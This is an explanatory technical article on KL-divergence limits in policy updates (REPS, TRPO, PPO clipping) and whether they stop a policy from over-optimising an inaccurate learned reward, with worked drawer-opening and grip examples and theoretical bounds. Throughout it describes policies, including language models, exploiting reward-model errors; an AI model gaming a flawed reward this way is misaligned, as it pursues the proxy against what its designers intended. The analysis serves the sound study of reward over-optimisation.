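# KL limits on policy updates as a guard against exploiting an inaccurate learned reward

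## Learned rewards, their errors, and distance between policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. In a board game, the designer can define the reward as one point for a win and none for a loss. For many other tasks nobody can write such a formula, so designers fit a function to human judgements and train the program on its output. This function, called a learned reward or reward model, contains errors because it only approximates the true reward, the quantity the designer wants maximised.

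A policy trained hard to maximise a learned reward will also exploit the reward's errors. In over-optimisation, further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. One guard is to limit how far the policy can move in a single training step. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Researchers adopted such limits to keep training stable under a correct reward, which does not show that they also protect against an incorrect one.

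### Policy, return and advantage

Suppose a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The state s is the set of sensor readings at a given moment, such as joint angles and camera images. The action a is the next motor command. The policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Some randomness in the policy is useful because an arm that always made the same movement would never find a better one.

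Each attempt produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a widely used KL-limited method, sets out the standard quantities built on the return. The value V(s) is the average return from state s onward under the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return if the arm takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

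Suppose the gripper already holds the handle. The policy pulls straight with probability 0.75, for an average return of 0.8, and pulls at an angle with probability 0.25, for an average return of 0.4. The value of the state is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Pulling straight therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, and pulling at an angle has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. A policy update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If the rewards that make up the returns come from a reward model, the advantages inherit its errors, and the update uses no other information about what the designer wanted.

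### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A formula for a well-opened drawer would have to cover scratches, jolts and the opening of the wrong drawer. Most people can nevertheless watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built learned rewards on such choices. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and video games, and recorded the preferred clip. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the learned reward summed over each clip, they assumed that

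P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which relates scores to paired comparisons much as Elo ratings relate to chess results. Its prediction depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. If the difference is 0, the model predicts an even split. If it is 1, the model predicts that 73% of choices favour clip 1, and if it is 2, 88%.

Fitting means adjusting the function, usually a neural network, until its predictions match the recorded choices. The cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch. For each pair, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A prediction of 88% adds 0.13 to the loss if the person agreed and 2.13 if the person chose the other clip. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, so comparisons don't determine the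 reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to zero mean and a constant spread before training the policy on it.

The loss includes only the pairs in the data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed the consequences for language models, where the comparisons typically come from the starting policy alone. Even with unlimited comparisons, the learned reward converges to the best approximation of human preferences on the starting policy's behaviour, which is generally not the best approximation on the behaviour that training later produces. Their argument assumes that the network cannot represent the human reward exactly, which is normally true. Limited data adds further errors. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, lists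 these two kinds of error separately, as approximation and estimation error, and adds a third, from optimising too hard against the learned reward.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes keeps the reward model's training data close to the policy's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback throughout training for this reason. When they collected it only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any.

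### How over-optimisation arises

The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, so a policy's average learned reward is its average true reward plus its average error. Training raises this sum by whichever part is easier to raise. A small average error on the original data offers little assurance. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that optimisation can concentrate on regions where the error is systematically large and positive.

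In an invented example, the arm already grips the correct handle and the policy chooses only the speed of the pull, v, in centimetres per second. Slow pulls waste time and fast ones tear the drawer off its runners, so the true reward is 1 − (v − 10)²/100, which peaks at v = 10. The starting policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so nearly all the clips that people compare show speeds between 2 and 8, where faster is always better. A straight line fitted to these comparisons has a slope of about 0.1 and, with a convenient zero point, is 0.25 + 0.1v.

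| Speed of pull (cm/s) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 0.00 |

Between speeds of 2 and 8, the line ranks every pair of pulls correctly, and a check against new comparisons from the starting policy would reveal no errors. Training on it pushes the speed up without limit. The true reward improves at first, even a little beyond the data, then falls back to its starting value at a speed of 15 and to zero at 20. Lambert distinguishes this pattern from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy does improve at the task the learned reward defines, but that task no longer matches the intended one.

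A learned reward can also be wrong about behaviour close to that of the starting policy. Robotics groups increasingly fine-tune policies with general-purpose reward models that score camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one of these models on a real-world version of the drawer task. It scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle drawer, and the policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before any training on that reward. Staying near the starting policy keeps a learner near the reward model's training data only if that policy, or one like it, produced the data. It does not protect against reward errors on behaviour that the starting policy already produces.

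### Measuring the distance between policies

For two distributions P and Q over the same actions, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. For policies, which hold a separate distribution for every state, practical methods usually average it over the states that the learner visits. The average can hide a large change in a rare state.

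The order of P and Q matters. Suppose the arm's old policy reaches for the middle drawer with probability 0.99 and the upper drawer with probability 0.01, and a new policy gives each drawer probability 0.50.

D(old‖new) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.50) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats

D(new‖old) = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats

The second figure is larger because it weights the change at the upper drawer by how often the new policy goes there. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), D(new‖old) is large when the new policy puts much probability where the old one put little, which is also where a reward fitted to the old policy's behaviour has little data. D(old‖new) is large when the new policy rarely does something the old one did often. Penalties on drift from the starting model commonly use D(new‖old),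 and limits on single updates often use D(old‖new).

For small changes, the two directions of KL divergence give closer values. Shifting the probabilities of two actions from 50/50 to 57/43 gives 0.01 nats in either direction, to two decimal places. Shifting them from 99/1 to 97/3 gives 0.009 nats for D(old‖new) and 0.013 for D(new‖old). A limit of about 0.01 nats therefore allows only a modest change in how often a common action is chosen, but allows a rare action to triple in frequency in a single update.

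### Two anchors, two forms

In the literature, a KL limit measures distance from either the current policy or the reference policy. The current policy is the policy just before an update, which also gathered the latest data; it changes with every update. The reference policy is fixed, usually at the start of training, and the distance from it measures total drift. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, note that the two "serve different purposes" in language-model training, where the same algorithm commonly uses both. The term "reference policy" can be confusing because its meaning varies. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it for either the previous policy or the initial model, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses it for the previous iterate in classical work and for the initial fine-tuned model in language-model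 practice.

A limit can also take two forms. A KL budget, ε, is a hard ceiling in nats. The policies whose KL divergence from the current policy is at most ε form the trust region, a term from numerical optimisation. A KL coefficient, β, instead subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence, without capping the divergence.

| Measured from | Budget | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | D(π_old‖π) ≤ ε in each update | estimated gain − β D(π_old‖π) in each update |
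| Reference policy | D(π‖π_ref) ≤ a ceiling for the whole run | learned reward − β D(π‖π_ref) throughout |

The drawer example shows how much it matters which policy the KL divergence is measured from. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence in either direction is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With σ = 1 and a budget of 0.02 nats measured from the current policy, each update can raise the mean speed by 0.2. After 25 updates the mean reaches 10, the best possible speed. After 75 it reaches 20, where the true reward of a pull is zero. Every update stays within the budget, and the 75 divergences add up to only 1.5 nats, but the final policy is 112.5 nats from the first because the updates all move the mean in the same direction and KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

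A KL penalty measured from the reference policy, by contrast, eventually stops the drift. The learned reward gains 0.1 for each unit of speed while the penalty grows with the square of the drift, so training settles where the two balance, at a mean speed of 5 + 0.1/β. That speed is 10 with β = 0.02 and 15 with β = 0.01. The designer can set the stopping point well only by knowing roughly where the learned reward becomes inaccurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats KL control as a hedge that limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw.

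With a suitable coefficient β, a KL penalty selects the same policy as a KL limit, because the penalized objective is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem. The matching β changes with the problem, however. If the scale of the learned reward doubles, the step doubles under a fixed β but stays at 0.2 under a fixed limit.

Some developers replace the reference policy with the current policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this reset as a remedy for stalled progress, because the KL penalty can dominate the objective late in a run and a reset lets the model keep improving. However, the reset also removes the limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that refreshing the reference weakens the tie to that model. Ackermann and colleagues also move the reference, but only after refitting the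 reward to suit the newer policy, which justifies the new reference in a way that a reset alone does not.

### Prevention or delay, and the choice of size

In the drawer example, a limit on each update delays the exploitation of a learned reward but does not prevent it. A result by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* suggests the same. They prove that, for a simplified class of language models, a sequence of heavily restrained local improvements, with the reference reset after each, reaches nearly the highest reward available. They assume the reward is exact. If it is flawed, the same process would lead towards the optimum of the flawed reward.

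Delaying exploitation of the learned reward's errors can still help, because training may end before it happens and people have more time to inspect the policy's behaviour, stop training, or collect new comparisons. However, the KL limit does not indicate when they should act. In numerical optimisation, a trust region shrinks when the measured improvement falls short of the predicted improvement. A learner with only a learned reward cannot make this check against the true reward, because it cannot measure it.

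It is also unclear whether one size of limit suits many tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that a single β is hard to choose across problems, or even within one problem as learning proceeds, and give this as the reason for the hard budget in the 2015 method. A budget in nats does not depend on the units of reward, which is a reason to use it more widely, but the size of the step it allows depends on how random the policy is. If the arm's speeds had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the same 0.02 nats would allow a step of only 0.02 centimetres per second, and the mean would need 250 updates instead of 25 to reach the best speed. A larger budget would reduce the number of updates, but each update would make a bigger change based on noisy advantage estimates.

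## How a KL limit shapes one policy update

When a learner can set the probability of every action freely, a policy update under a KL budget has an exact solution. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) derived it in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* for a robot-learning method of the same name (REPS). They wanted to guard against limited data rather than a flawed reward. A learner that always switches to the best action observed so far often improves quickly and then stops at a mediocre policy, because it no longer tries anything else. REPS therefore limits how far the new policy can move from the data. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) later applied the idea to large neural networks, but they control the KL divergence less exactly.

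### The exact solution

Consider a single state in which each action a has an estimated advantage A(a). The update solves

maximise Σ π(a) A(a)

subject to Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π_old(a)] ≤ ε and Σ π(a) = 1

Without the KL constraint, the solution is the greedy update, which puts all the probability on the action with the highest estimate. To include the constraints, the derivation attaches a price to each of them, β for the KL divergence and λ for the total probability:

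L = Σ π(a) A(a) + β {ε − Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π_old(a)]} + λ {1 − Σ π(a)}

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each π(a) is zero:

A(a) − β ln [π(a)/π_old(a)] − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only rescale the probabilities. Solving for π(a) gives

π_new(a) = π_old(a) exp[A(a)/β] / Z, where Z = Σ π_old(b) exp[A(b)/β]

The update adds A(a)/β to the log-probability of each action and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A very large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, and the update becomes greedy as β approaches zero. The update can only reweight actions that have nonzero probability under the old policy.

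The designer chooses ε, and ε determines β. Substituting the solution back into L leaves a function of β alone, the dual function:

g(β) = βε + β ln Z

The slope of g with respect to β is ε − D(π_new‖π_old), so g reaches its minimum at the β for which the divergence equals the budget ε. Because g is convex, a standard numerical optimiser finds this minimum. If even the greedy policy lies within the budget, β falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

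For real tasks, which have many states, the full version of REPS limits how far the joint distribution of states and actions can move, so it also restricts which states the new policy visits. It replaces the advantage with the Bellman error, which is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Minimising the dual yields these state values and β (η in the paper) together.

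### One wrong estimate

Suppose the robot arm can hold the drawer handle with three grips, each with probability 1/3, and their estimated values are 0, 1 and 2. Values give the same update as advantages, because a constant added to every action's value cancels when dividing by Z. With ε = 0.1, the dual function has its minimum of 1.361 at about β = 1.76, compared with 1.409 at β = 1 and 1.410 at β = 3. At β = 1.76, the exponentials exp(0), exp(1/β) and exp(2/β) are 1, 1.77 and 3.12. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53.

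Now suppose the third grip damages the handle, so that its true value is −1.

| | Estimated value | True value | Old policy | After KL-limited update | After greedy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grip | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Second grip | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Third grip | 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Average estimated value | | | 1.00 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Average true value | | | 0.00 | −0.23 | −1.00 |

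The limited update lowers true value by 0.23, while the greedy update lowers it by 1. However, the limited update's estimated gain is also smaller, at 0.36 against 1, so the true loss per unit of estimated gain falls only from 1 to 0.64. The limit protects mainly by making the step smaller. It does little to improve the step's direction, and the worst grip still ends up with the highest probability.

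Whether the next batch of data corrects the error depends on the error's source. If the third grip scored well in a few lucky attempts, the next batch will correct the estimate, since more than half of the new attempts will use that grip. If the learned reward itself overrates the grip, the next batch will repeat the error, however many attempts it contains. If the estimates stay the same, the probability of the third grip rises to 0.73 after the second update and 0.91 after the third, and the average true value falls to −0.53 and then −0.82. The fourth update can be fully greedy, because moving the remaining probability to the third grip requires a KL divergence of only 0.098 nats. When the error in the reward persists, this KL limit therefore spreads the damage of one greedy update over four updates.

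### The scale of the reward

Multiplying all three estimates by ten, to 0, 10 and 20, changes the update under a fixed β but not under a fixed budget. With the budget fixed at 0.1 nats, β also grows tenfold, to 17.6, and the new probabilities are again 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53. With β fixed at 1.76, the third grip receives a probability of 0.997, and this nearly greedy update moves the policy 1.08 nats, almost eleven times the budget.

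A fixed budget has the opposite weakness when the estimates hardly differ. If they are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the differences may be only noise, yet the exact update still uses the whole budget and produces the same three probabilities. A fixed β of 1.76 would raise the third grip's probability only from 0.333 to 0.335.

Rescaling the reward makes a fixed β easier to use. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO code does this by dividing rewards by a running standard deviation of their discounted sum. Choosing the KL limit ε still takes judgement. Peters and colleagues advise basing it on the problem and the number of samples, and warn that too large a value can destroy the policy.

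### How TRPO approximates the budget

A neural network computes all its action probabilities from shared parameters, so a learner cannot adjust each probability separately. TRPO, the 2015 method of Schulman and colleagues, searches for new parameters θ instead:

maximise the average of [π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s)] A(s,a) over the old policy's data

subject to the average of D(π_old‖π_θ) over the visited states ≤ ε

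The ratio of new to old action probabilities weights each sampled action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it. TRPO measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction from REPS and compares only the action probabilities within each state. It limits the average divergence over states, whereas the underlying theory limits the largest divergence in any state, which would require a constraint for each state.

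The exact problem is still too hard to solve for a large network, so TRPO simplifies it near the old policy. For a small parameter change Δ, the estimated gain is approximately linear, gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient. The KL divergence is approximately quadratic, ½ΔᵀFΔ. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly changes in the parameters alter the action probabilities. The best step within the budget is then

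Δ = √(2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g) × F⁻¹g

F has a row and a column for every parameter. The network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so F would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient algorithm, which approximates F⁻¹g from products of F with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough, and they computed the products on a tenth of the data.

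The linear and quadratic approximations can fail for larger steps, so TRPO ends each update with a line search. It tries the full step, computes the KL divergence and estimated gain without those approximations, and shrinks the step until the divergence is within the limit and the gain is positive. Schulman and colleagues found that without the line search, a step occasionally ruined the policy.

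In the three-grip example, if the policy has a single parameter x and gives each grip a probability proportional to exp(x × estimated value), starting from x = 0, the Fisher information is the variance of the estimated values under the old policy, 2/3. The formula gives x = √(0.2 ÷ 2/3) = 0.55, close to 1/β = 0.57 in the exact REPS update. The probabilities become 0.17, 0.30 and 0.52, and the actual divergence is 0.098 nats, so the line search accepts the full step.

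### How PPO replaces the budget

PPO, which Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes ordinary gradient steps, without F or a line search, and makes several passes over each batch of data. One version subtracts β D(π_old‖π_θ) from the estimated gain and adjusts β between updates to keep the divergence near a target. The other version uses clipping and doesn't compute a KL divergence.

Clipping works on the ratio r = π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which starts at 1 for every action. With a margin c, often 0.2, each sampled action contributes

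min { r A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) A }

where the clip function replaces any r outside the range by the nearest end of the range. (Papers usually write ε for this margin, but it is not a KL budget.) For an action with a positive advantage, the contribution stops growing once r exceeds 1.2. For an action with a negative advantage, it stops growing once r falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still reverse the change.

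The three grips have advantages of −1, 0 and +1. With clipping, the incentive to change their probabilities ends at 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40, which together give a policy 0.014 nats from the old one. Multiplying the advantages by ten would not change these probabilities, so the limit set by clipping, like a KL budget, does not depend on the scale of the reward.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that if every ratio stayed within the range, the KL divergence D(π_old‖π_θ) could not exceed −ln(1 − c), or 0.22 nats for c = 0.2. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a much lower approximate limit of c²/2, or 0.02 nats. The lower figure is close to the true maximum of 0.0204 nats, because the ratios must average 1 under the old policy and therefore cannot all fall together. It also agrees with a measurement by Schulman and colleagues on a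 simulated hopping robot, where the clipped objective was highest at about 0.02 nats from the old policy.

### Why clipping does not strictly bound the KL divergence

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not penalize further movement. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, each with probability 0.5, whose advantages are +1 and −1. With the clipping parameter c = 0.2, the clipped objective reaches its maximum of 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, at a divergence of 0.02 nats. At 0.99 and 0.01, the objective is still 0.2, but the divergence is 1.61 nats. As the second probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit while the objective stays the same.

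Other samples can push a ratio across this flat region. All the samples share the network's parameters, so a gradient step that raises the probability of one action can also change the probability of another whose ratio is already outside the range. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that this can drive the ratio further out. The condition for this to happen held in 25% to 45% of samples across their tasks. Ratios rose above 4 on almost all tasks, although the upper limit of the range was 1.2. Optimisers with momentum make the problem worse because they keep applying earlier gradients.

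Clipping has no effect on PPO's first gradient step on each batch. Every probability ratio is exactly 1 at that point, so, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, the size of the step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. In their experiments, PPO repeatedly exceeded its ratio limit. With a well-tuned learning rate, however, it kept the average KL divergence on a simulated humanoid within the 0.07-nat limit they set for TRPO. PPO can therefore keep updates small in practice, but much of the restraint comes from the optimiser's settings.

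Bounding the sampled ratios would not limit the KL divergence either. Suppose a batch contains only the second grip. Its ratio can stay at 1 while the probability of the first grip falls towards zero and that of the third rises towards 2/3, which makes D(π_old‖π_θ) arbitrarily large. Wang and colleagues proved this more generally for three or more discrete actions and for normal distributions. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in PPO, whose clipping does not constrain unsampled actions.

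In language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), the ratio can also be a poor guide to the size of a change. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 with a rare one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The common token's ratio is 0.81, inside the usual clipping range, while the rare token's is 100, far outside it. If all other tokens are counted as a single action, the KL divergence is 0.18 nats for the fall and less than 0.01 for the rise. Clipping therefore permits the fall and resists the rise, although the fall is about nineteen times larger in KL divergence.

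Small changes also accumulate over a long response. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, no token comes near the clipping limit, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Developers have not settled on a remedy. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token separately, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip an average ratio for the whole response. Li and colleagues instead clip according to the cumulative ratio of the text so far, with an allowance that grows with its length.

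Many PPO implementations also monitor the KL divergence directly. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes early stopping as a common addition, where training on a batch ends once the measured divergence becomes too large. Other methods replace the clipping rule. Wang and colleagues test the KL divergence instead of the ratio and reverse the incentive once the divergence exceeds the limit. Qi and colleagues use an estimate of the divergence to decide which updates to block, and *TROLL* (2025) projects the policy back into an explicit trust region.

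### Exploration and stability

An update can use up its KL budget by making the policy less random. Suppose the arm draws its pulling speed from a normal distribution, and an update keeps the mean but multiplies the standard deviation by k, with k below 1. The cost is

D(π_new‖π_old) = ln(1/k) + (k² − 1)/2

For small changes this is approximately (1 − k)², so a KL limit of ε allows the standard deviation to fall by about √ε. The table gives exact results for both directions of KL divergence, starting from a standard deviation of 1.

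| Budget and direction | Cut per update | Standard deviation after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats, D(new‖old), as in REPS | 10% | 0.126 |
| 0.1 nats, D(new‖old), as in REPS | 30% | 0.00085 |
| 0.01 nats, D(old‖new), as in TRPO | 9% | 0.144 |
| 0.1 nats, D(old‖new), as in TRPO | 25% | 0.0033 |

When the mean already sits on a peak of the estimated value, an update uses its whole KL budget to narrow the distribution, because moving the mean would lower the estimate. When the estimated reward is linear, like the one fitted to the slow pulls in the drawer example, the exact update moves the mean and leaves the spread unchanged. Most updates fall between these extremes, so the table shows the worst case. Narrowing is also weaker when an action has several independent parts, because their divergences add up. If a budget of 0.01 nats is divided evenly among six joints, the distribution for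 each joint narrows by only about 4%.

A small budget slows learning when the estimates are good. If the spread stays at 1, moving the mean speed from 5 to 10 takes 36 updates with ε = 0.01 and 12 with ε = 0.1. But the small budget is faster if the policy first spends 20 updates narrowing around a false peak and people then correct the learned reward so that it favours faster pulls. Steps shrink in proportion to the spread, so with the spreads that REPS leaves, the same move takes about 280 updates with the small budget and about 13,000 with the large one, unless the spread widens again.

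A narrow policy also produces little evidence that its peak is false, because it rarely tries other speeds. A small KL limit allows more time for that evidence to arrive and reduces the damage from any one noisy batch, but it cannot guarantee enough exploration. For example, Peters and colleagues found that in simulated table tennis, REPS could settle early at a success rate of about 39% after a weak start, while better starting policies led to as much as 59%.

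Clipping creates a different problem because it most strongly restrains increases in the probability of rare actions. Qi and colleagues note that in language models, these include tokens that matter for exploration. An entropy bonus directly counters the loss of randomness by rewarding the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. Schulman and colleagues included it as an option in PPO but left it out of their simulated-robot experiments.

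A penalty measured from a reference policy restricts exploration in another way. Maximising the average learned reward R minus β D(π‖π_ref) gives a solution of the same form as the REPS update:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp[R(a)/β]

Here, though, the formula describes the policy at the end of training, not after a single update. Suppose the reference policy uses a certain grip once in 1,000 attempts, and the grip earns a reward 1 higher than any alternative. With β = 0.25, the grip's probability settles at 5%, however long training continues. If each update may instead move up to 0.01 nats from the current policy, with KL measured in the TRPO direction, the probability can pass 50% on the eleventh update. A strong pull towards the reference policy therefore limits useful discoveries as well as the exploitation of reward errors.

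The pull towards the reference policy can also keep a policy from becoming too narrow. Suppose the learned reward equals the drawer's true reward, 1 − (v − 10)²/100, and the reference policy has a standard deviation of 1. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 then holds the final standard deviation at 0.71. A KL budget measured from the current policy sets no minimum, so repeated updates can shrink the standard deviation towards zero.

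## What theory guarantees when the reward is wrong

Two theorems bound how much a single KL-limited update can lower a policy's return, measured by the reward the update maximises. If that reward is learned, a bound on the true return also requires an assumption about the size of the reward's errors.

### Bounds on the optimised return

The estimated gain from an update is based on states that the old policy visited. The new policy acts differently, so it also reaches other states, where the estimate may be wrong. For example, if the robot arm starts to approach the drawer from the left, it will spend time in positions that the old data hardly cover. The theorems bound the resulting error.

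Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. In the 2015 TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues proved that

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × (largest D(π_old‖π_new) in any state), where C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

Here L is the return estimated on the old policy's states, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action. For the old policy, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals J(π_old). A new policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot have a lower return than the old one, so repeating the step never lowers the return.

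For the average divergence over states, which practical methods limit, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a separate bound. If an update maximises the estimated gain while keeping the average D(π_new‖π_old) within ε, then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ −√(2ε) γα / (1 − γ)²

To find α, average the old policy's advantages over the new policy's actions in each state, and take the largest result, ignoring its sign.

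With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows the return to fall by 1,400α. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, so the bound is informative only when α is below about 0.07. The bound loosens quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The table uses ε = 0.01 throughout.

| Discount γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Highest possible return | Largest fall the bound allows |
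|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 12.7α |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 1,400α |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 141,000α |

The bound on the worst possible fall in return grows with the square of the horizon. One factor of the horizon appears because the return sums rewards over every step, and the other because a changed action can alter every later state. To keep the worst possible fall at a fixed share of the highest return, a task with a horizon ten times longer needs a KL budget about a hundred times smaller.

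Updates that followed the theory exactly would be tiny. Suppose the arm chooses between three grips in every state, with advantages of −1, 0 and +1 and a discount of 0.99. Maximising the TRPO bound raises the probability of the best grip from 0.3333 to 0.3342. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is then 2 millionths of a nat, nearly 5,000 times smaller than a budget of 0.01 nats. Schulman and colleagues noted that the theoretical penalty gives very small steps, and Achiam and colleagues made the same point about discounts close to 1. Both groups used a fixed budget in practice. The proofs show that a sufficiently small step is safe, but they don't establish that a step of 0.01 nats qualifies.

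The proof by Achiam and colleagues also shows why the bound does not apply to the true reward. The old policy always lies inside its own trust region and has an estimated gain of zero, so the best policy in the region has an estimated gain of at least zero. This holds only for the reward that the update maximises. Under any other reward, the same update can have a negative estimated gain. Their method can also limit other quantities, such as damage, but only if the learner measures each one and includes it as a constraint. A designer with only a learned reward has no measurement of the true reward to use as a constraint.

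### The missing term for one decision

For a single decision, a short calculation supplies a bound on the reward error. Let the learned reward of action a be its true reward plus an error e(a) between −M and M. An update then changes the expected error by

Σ [π_new(a) − π_old(a)] e(a) ≤ M Σ |π_new(a) − π_old(a)| ≤ M√(2ε)

The first step replaces every error with the worst case. The second applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions by √(2D), where D is their KL divergence in either direction. The change in true value is therefore at least the learned gain minus M√(2ε). With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, M√(2ε) is about 0.14.

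Some errors nearly reach this limit. Suppose the arm uses two grips equally often, and the learned reward overrates the first by 1 and underrates the second by 1, so the expected error is zero. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the first grip's probability to 57%, which raises the expected error to 0.14.

A smaller budget reduces the possible harm, but it reduces the learned gain in the same proportion. When the exact update is small, it changes the true value by approximately

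√(2ε) × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward over the current policy's actions, and ρ is the correlation between learned and true reward over those actions. The budget affects only the size of the change, while the correlation determines its sign. In the earlier example, where the learned reward overrated the third grip, the correlation is −0.5, so every sufficiently small update lowers the true value. When the arm chooses its pulling speed with the straight-line reward, the correlation is positive while the mean speed is below 10, zero at 10 and negative beyond.

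The figure of 0.14 does not hold for long tasks. If the error at every step lies between −M and M, the general theorem of Achiam and colleagues limits the change in the expected total error to M√(2ε)/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,400M. But the discounted errors in one attempt always add up to between −100M and 100M, so their expected total can't change by more than 200M, and the bound gives no information.

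For a language model, one can treat the whole response as a single decision, but ε must then limit the KL divergence over the whole response. The expected error can never change by more than 2M, so the bound M√(2ε) is uninformative once ε reaches 2 nats. A 1,000-token response reaches that level at an average of only 0.002 nats per token.

### Accumulation over many updates

As in the drawer example, repeated shifts of a normal distribution in one direction move the policy much further from its start than the sum of the individual KL divergences. In general, n equal shifts of ε nats each end n²ε nats from the start, so 100 updates of 0.01 nats end 100 nats away, although their individual divergences add up to only 1 nat.

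If the shifts pointed in independent random directions, they would partly cancel, and the expected divergence would be nε, or 1 nat. Shifts caused by sampling noise are closer to this case, so limiting each update protects better against noise than against a persistent error in the reward.

In the example with two grips, if the learned reward continues to favour the overrated grip, repeated updates of 0.01 nats give that grip all the probability at the eleventh update. Cutting the budget ε by a factor of ten raises this only to about 35 updates, because the number of updates grows with the square root of the reduction in budget.

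Preventing the exploitation of the reward, and not only delaying it, requires at least one further safeguard:

- **Fresh feedback.** New comparisons on the current policy's behaviour can reduce M where the policy now acts. They cost human time, and the designer has to collect them before the policy has moved far.
- **Early stopping.** After n updates, the expected error has changed by at most nM√(2ε). With ε = 0.01, stopping after five updates limits the change to 0.71M.
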